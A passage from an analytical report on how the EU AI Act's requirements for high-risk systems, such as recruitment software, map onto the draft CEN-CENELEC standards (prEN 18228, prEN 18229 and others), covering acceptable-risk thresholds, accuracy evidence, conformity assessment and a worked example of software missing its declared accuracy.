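According to *Risk Management for MDR*, by the consultancy NAMSA, applying the standard demonstrates conformity with general requirements 3 to 5 and 8 of the Medical Device Regulation, but the standard does not address requirements 1 and 2. Under requirement 4, residual risk must be "judged acceptable", for each hazard and overall, and Article 9(5) of the AI Act uses nearly the same words. The standard's coverage of requirement 4 is the best evidence that a standard can cover such a provision without setting acceptable risk levels.

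The standard leaves out Requirement 1, under which a device's risks must be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient and compatible with a high level of protection. NAMSA also still lists the manufacturer's policy on risk acceptance as a key difference between the standard and the regulation. A manufacturer therefore has to justify the result separately from the process. For many devices, it must justify the result to a notified body, which can challenge its criteria before the device goes on sale. Providers of recruitment software can assess themselves, so their acceptability criteria may face no outside challenge until something goes wrong.

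Machinery law offers a less favourable precedent. "Type A" machinery standards set out basic concepts and design principles for all machines. One of them, EN ISO 12100, covers risk assessment and risk reduction. When the Commission listed these standards under the Machinery Directive, it noted that applying them alone was not enough to ensure conformity and did not give a full presumption of conformity. Manufacturers can use "type C" standards, which set detailed requirements for particular machines, such as saws or presses.

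prEN 18228 resembles a type A standard because it applies to every kind of AI system, and JTC 21 has no counterpart to a type C standard for recruitment software. The comparison is imperfect, since the Machinery Directive's requirements mostly concern the machine, whereas most of Article 9 concerns the process itself. prEN 18228 could therefore cover much more of Article 9 than EN ISO 12100 covered of the directive. The machinery note is most relevant to Article 9(5), where a general method has to produce an acceptable result for a particular product.

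### Who should set the limit?

JTC 21 argues that providers should set the limit because the standard covers such a broad range of systems. A wrongful rejection by recruitment software and a missed tumour differ so much in severity that no single error rate could suit both. A fixed number might also become obsolete quickly, or encourage providers to stop improving once they reach it. The Joint Research Centre brief supports part of this case, accepting that a general standard may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system.

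Some legal scholars also prefer judgement to a rigid rule. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* criticised the Commission's original proposal for requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it called unworkable if read narrowly. It preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* likewise proposes adjusting the duties to the severity and uncertainty of the risk, drawing on the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable". Under both approaches, others can still judge whether a provider's choice is reasonable, so the provider cannot choose any number it likes.

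*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major framework for AI regulation defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or specifies how to verify that a system meets the threshold. It cites Ebers, who complains that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. It also cites Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, who argue that the Act confuses the acceptability of a risk with trustworthiness. In their view, a company's judgement that a risk is acceptable lacks the institutional legitimacy that trust requires.

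*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) adds that no document, from the Act's 2021 impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines, gives a specific method for calculating risk. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) argues that management-system standards govern whether risk management happens, not "what testing the system reveals". Its authors build tools for AI audits, so they have an interest in saying this gap exists, but the two recruitment tools show that it does.

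The critics are right about Company B, but a universal error rate would not solve the problem. A standard for recruitment software could set a limit, or at least require every provider to compare its tool with the same benchmark and report results for the same groups. Until such a standard exists, prEN 18228 could require providers to justify their criteria against a named comparator, such as human recruiters or competing products. An assessor could check that justification without knowing the ideal error rate.

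### Annex ZA and the timetable

The legal effect of prEN 18228 will depend on its Annex ZA. The row for Article 9(5) is the one to check in the published version. If that row covers the paragraph without conditions and the Commission cites the standard without restrictions, an authority that objects to B's 8% will have to prove that the risk is unacceptable. If the row covers only the procedure for judging acceptability, B will have to justify accepting the risk. The row's coverage also affects how easily B can meet the condition that EN 18286 attaches to Article 17(1)(g).

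The draft went out on 7 May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment. The comment period ended on 30 June in Greece, according to ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026), while DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November for Germany. Under the accelerated procedure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee can skip the final vote if the enquiry result is positive and leave the comments for the next version. Objections to clause 4.4 might therefore not change the first edition.

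A negative result would mean more work, but not necessarily a long delay. ETUC reported that the draft of EN 18286 failed its enquiry, which closed at the end of January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC still adopted the standard less than six months later.

iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18228. The Commission's standardisation request expires on 28 February 2027, so on that schedule the Commission would have to extend or replace the request, as it did with the previous one in 2025. It would then have to assess and cite the standard. For EN 18286, the dates given by Digital Policy Alert put about three months between adoption and citation. At the same pace, prEN 18228 would be cited in early July 2027, five months before Article 9 starts to apply to recruitment software. If the schedule slips by more than that, the recruitment company will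 have to show that it complies with Article 9 without any presumption of conformity.

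## Showing that the system itself meets Articles 10 to 15

The recruitment company now has a quality management system and a risk management process, but it still has to show how well its software ranks applicants. Articles 10 to 15 require evidence about the software, its data and its technical documentation. Each article sets out work the provider must do and a result it must achieve. "Deployers" in the table are organisations that use an AI system, such as an employer that buys the recruitment software.

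| Article | What the provider must do | What the system, its data or its file must achieve | Standard | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, data | Manage how it chooses, collects and prepares data and checks them for bias | Relevant, sufficiently representative data, as complete and free of errors as possible | prEN 18284 (datasets), prEN 18283 (bias) | In development |
| 11, technical documentation | Write the file before release and keep it up to date | A file that demonstrates compliance with Section 2 | EN 18286, for the first sentence of Article 11(1) only | Cited |
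| 12, record-keeping | Work out which events the system needs to log | Automatic logging throughout the system's life | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| 13, transparency | Write instructions for use | Output that deployers can interpret and use properly | prEN 18229-2 | Draft due January 2027 |
| 14, human oversight | Choose oversight measures that suit the risk | A system that people can understand, override and stop | prEN 18229-3 | Draft, September 2026 |
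| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Choose accuracy metrics and declare the levels in the instructions | An appropriate level of all three, and consistent performance | prEN 18229-4 (accuracy), prEN 18229-5 (robustness), prEN 18282 (cybersecurity) | In development |

### The state of the drafts

Older documents number several of these standards differently. In December 2025, ETUC reported that JTC 21 was preparing two "trustworthiness" standards: prEN 18229-1 on logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 has since divided them into five parts.

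Part 1 of prEN 18229 now deals only with logging. It went out for enquiry on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027 (CEN, *AI trustworthiness framework*). Part 2 covers transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, but the German standards body's listing still has accuracy and robustness in the title and dates the draft to January 2027 (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*). DIN has a September 2026 draft of Part 3, on human oversight. Accuracy and robustness have become Parts 4 and 5, and DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both projects. References to prEN 18229-2 in documents from 2025, such as the draft of EN 18286, therefore mean the standard on accuracy.

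Portail Qualité listed the standards on datasets, bias and cybersecurity as under development in July 2026. ETUC reported that the Commission had reviewed a working draft of the cybersecurity standard in late 2025 and found that it needed improvements before it could give a presumption of conformity. The drafting team then began a comprehensive rewrite.

The accuracy standard will probably come too late for the first providers that need it. EN 18286 took just under a year to go from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, JTC 21 would have to start the enquiry on the accuracy draft by about 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when Article 15 starts to apply to recruitment software. JTC 21 can presumably reuse its work on the old Part 2, but the recruitment company should plan to prove accuracy without a cited standard.

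### Limits, methods and choices left to the provider

None of JTC 21's public descriptions of these standards mentions a minimum level of performance. Most describe ways of measuring. According to ETUC, the dataset standard defines metrics and a method for assessing how representative, relevant, complete and correct a dataset is.

The bias standard defines measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. ETUC's description includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", which is slightly worrying because a provider could write a specification that ignores the software's effect on older applicants. But ETUC also says the standard applies "in the context of the AI Act", and Article 10 requires providers to look for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, whatever their specifications contain.

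The CEN draft on logging lets the provider determine, within limits, how traceable the system needs to be for its intended purpose. The provider then answers set questions about the hazardous situations it has identified, and the answers determine which further requirements apply. For instance, if a harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its source.

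The draft also gives traceability a testable definition. An authority or the provider must be able to verify from the logs that the system was operating like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. An assessor could pick ten rejected applicants and check whether the logs allow this for each of them, so the software can fail the test even without a numerical threshold.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* calls checks of this kind "tests" and distinguishes them from "controls", such as procedures, documents and organisational safeguards. All seven of its checks on human oversight are controls, while five of its seven checks on robustness and safety are tests. Checks on human oversight could include tests as well. For example, the recruitment company could slip 50 wrongly rejected applicants into the cases that recruiters review and count how many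 of those rejections they overturn.

The paper's only check under "accuracy and uncertainty" is whether the system's confidence scores match its performance. Software that reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time would pass, but the company would still have to decide whether 60% is good enough for choosing between job applicants.

### What the Commission asked for on accuracy

The European Commission's standardisation request defines accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. It warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible metric. Recruitment software can have high statistical accuracy and still be useless. If a panel of experts would shortlist 200 out of 2,000 applicants, software that rejects everyone makes the right decision for 1,800 of them, which gives it a statistical accuracy of 90%.

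Under the request, the accuracy standard must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" accuracy metrics and levels, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also contain specifications "ensuring an appropriate level of accuracy". A procedure can satisfy the first requirement but not necessarily the second, because a provider can select a low level of accuracy, declare it honestly and measure it reliably.

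Where justified, the standard must also establish tools and metrics for particular AI systems, so that providers can measure accuracy against "suitably defined levels". The request does not specify who defines those levels or when the tools and metrics are justified. It leaves a similar gap on human oversight, because it refers to a later section for requirements on sector-specific specifications, but that section contains none.

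### The dispute over thresholds

Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that general AI standards cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector, much as JTC 21 argues about limits on risk. They add that the acceptable error rate depends on factors outside the AI system, such as how operators respond to its warnings. Bisconti is himself involved in the standards work, and StandICT.eu names him as a chair on its page for the transparency standard.

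Critics such as Ebers, whom *Bounding the Black Box* cites, object that providers assess their own systems. This objection is especially strong for accuracy. The provider of recruitment software, for example, chooses the metric, the accuracy level and the test cases, and then runs the test. Declaring the result in the software's instructions helps employers compare products, but it does little for applicants, who don't choose the software and may never see those instructions.

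The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The JRC researchers wanted explicit outcomes but did not insist on an accuracy threshold for every system. Bisconti and Galisai want robustness requirements to come with test suites and documented acceptance criteria. They still disagree about whether anyone other than the provider should set the required level for a particular use.

Bisconti and Galisai propose using sector-specific standards, which they call profiles, to show that a system meets Articles 10 to 15. The general standard would define families of tests, and each profile would add thresholds and operating conditions. A profile for medical triage could require a minimum sensitivity (the share of ill patients the tool detects) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). It could also require the tool's confidence scores to be reliable for each demographic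 group. A rail profile could use the same families of tests with different thresholds.

This is the best answer to the critics, and the standardisation request allows specifications for particular sectors, naming biometric systems as a possible subject. However, JTC 21's more specialised projects are organised by technology rather than sector. ETUC describes one draft on evaluating computer vision (prEN 18281) and an international draft on evaluating systems that process language. A standard on computer vision may apply to both medical scans and factory cameras, so the same difficulty in setting a common limit arises.

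Profiles would also create work for the authorities. Bisconti and Galisai warn that sector and digital regulators might each assume that the other is responsible for a particular control. In sectors with their own product laws, the 2026 amendment may reduce this overlap. The European Union wants the Commission to be able to limit particular AI Act requirements where those laws protect people equally well. No such law covers recruitment software.

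Even without a recruitment profile, a general accuracy standard could make it harder for providers to mark their own work by requiring them all to report confidence intervals, the variation between repeated runs and the conditions under which the results hold. Bisconti and Galisai also suggest that providers supply a test environment where outsiders can rerun the tests. An authority could then check the declared accuracy level, though it would still have to judge whether that level was appropriate.

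### Who checks the evidence

Under Article 43, the recruitment company carries out its own conformity assessment, following the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines the technical documentation to decide whether the software meets the essential requirements. It must also verify that its design and development process and its post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation.

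The consistency check can expose problems that the company would miss by reading the file alone. For example, the technical documentation might report a test on 2,000 applicants, while the development records show that engineers had already used data from the same 2,000 people to adjust the software. The test would then provide little evidence of how the software treats new applicants.

Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the quality management system, audits it periodically after approval, and separately examines the AI system's technical documentation. A certificate for the quality management system therefore completes only half of the procedure. The notified body can ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can also challenge the provider's choice of accuracy level, but without a profile it has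 no agreed figure to compare it with.

Article 43(1) has special rules for the biometric systems in Annex III, such as software that identifies faces in a crowd. Their providers may choose between Annex VI and Annex VII if they have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, to show compliance with Section 2. They must use Annex VII if the standards do not exist or if they have applied only part of them. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, providers must use Annex VII for the restricted part.

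A provider of face recognition software that has applied EN 18286, the only harmonised standard cited, has a weak case for assessing itself. Article 43(1) concerns standards used to demonstrate compliance with Section 2, and EN 18286 covers just one sentence of that section. Unless the Commission adopts common specifications for the rest of that section, the provider needs a notified body. It should approach one early, since the European Union gave delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks as one reason for the 2026 amendment.

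If the remaining standards were cited, a biometric provider that applied them in full could switch to Annex VI and do without the notified body. If those standards contained no thresholds, the provider would then choose the level of accuracy and be the only one to assess it before release. The critics' objection is therefore more serious for biometric systems than for recruitment software, which never required an outside assessor.

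### Proving accuracy without a cited standard

If a provider has not applied a harmonised standard, Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe in detail how the provider met the essential requirements and to list any other standards and specifications it used. The recruitment company could use ISO/IEC 4213, an international standard on measuring the performance of classification and recommendation systems, which Portail Qualité lists as under development. Using it would make the company's method easier to defend but would give no presumption of conformity.

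For accuracy, the file should explain why the chosen metric suits the task and why the declared level is appropriate given the risks to applicants. It should describe where the test cases came from, who decided the correct answers, and how the results differ between groups of applicants. The company also needs to show that another tester would get similar results. Bisconti and Galisai recommend measuring a baseline with fixed settings and software versions, then varying the conditions to reflect real use. They expect an AI system's measured properties to remain stable, even if its output is not identical each time.

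A test report is evidence for the version that the provider tested. If the provider tested version 3.1 and sells version 3.2, it has to either repeat the test or show that the old results still apply. The CEN-CENELEC draft of EN 18286 requires providers to be able to link each version of an AI system to its documentation and to the customers that received it.

### When the software misses its declared level

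In a hypothetical example, the instructions for the recruitment software declare an accuracy of 92%, meaning that its shortlisting decisions match those of a panel of experienced recruiters for 92% of applicants. A year after release, the company runs a scheduled validation on 2,000 new applicants, of whom the panel would shortlist 1,000. The software's decisions match the panel's for 1,790 of the 2,000, or 89.5%.

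The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with this result, is about 88.2% to 90.8%. Chance is a poor explanation for the result, because if the true rate were still 92%, fewer than one test in 10,000 would produce a rate this low.

A smaller test would have been less conclusive. With 179 correct decisions out of 200, the rate would also be 89.5%, but the interval would run from about 85% to 94% and include the declared level. A test plan should therefore specify the number of cases, the pass mark, and whether the measured rate or the lower end of the interval has to reach 92%.

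In this example the company followed every procedure. It set the limit in advance, used suitable cases, and recorded and signed the results. An auditor who checked only those steps would find nothing wrong, even though the software does not reach its declared accuracy. The CEN-CENELEC draft defines any unfulfilled requirement as a nonconformity, so the company has to respond through its quality management system.

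The company has to evaluate the risk again, because the draft requires a risk evaluation based on validation results. If 150 of the 210 errors are wrongful rejections, the software rejects 15% of the applicants whom the panel would shortlist. The company must compare that figure, which cannot be calculated from the 92% total alone, with its criteria for acceptable risk.

The provider also has to correct the software already in use. Under the draft, it can bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and it must tell deployers about the nonconformity and what it has done. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also inform the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale. An employer that relied on the 92% figure may want recruiters to review more rejections in the meantime.

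In the draft, corrective action means removing the cause of the problem so that it does not recur. Perhaps applicants have started to describe their experience differently, in which case the company may need to validate the software more often. Or the original test may have contained too many easy cases, which would cast doubt on any other products the company tested in the same way.

The company might prefer to change the instructions to declare 88%. That would make the declaration true, but the company would still need to show that 88% is an appropriate level for recruitment under Article 15. The reasons it gave for choosing 92% may make this difficult.

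Retraining the software may restore its accuracy, but the company has to test the new version on cases it did not use for the retraining. If the change affects compliance and the company did not foresee it in the initial conformity assessment, the change is a "substantial modification", and the company must repeat the assessment.

If the company files the report and keeps selling the software as 92% accurate, its quality management system is also nonconforming, because the draft requires corrective action when the provider's processes do not achieve their intended results. An assessor should therefore ask to see a failed test and the decisions that followed it.
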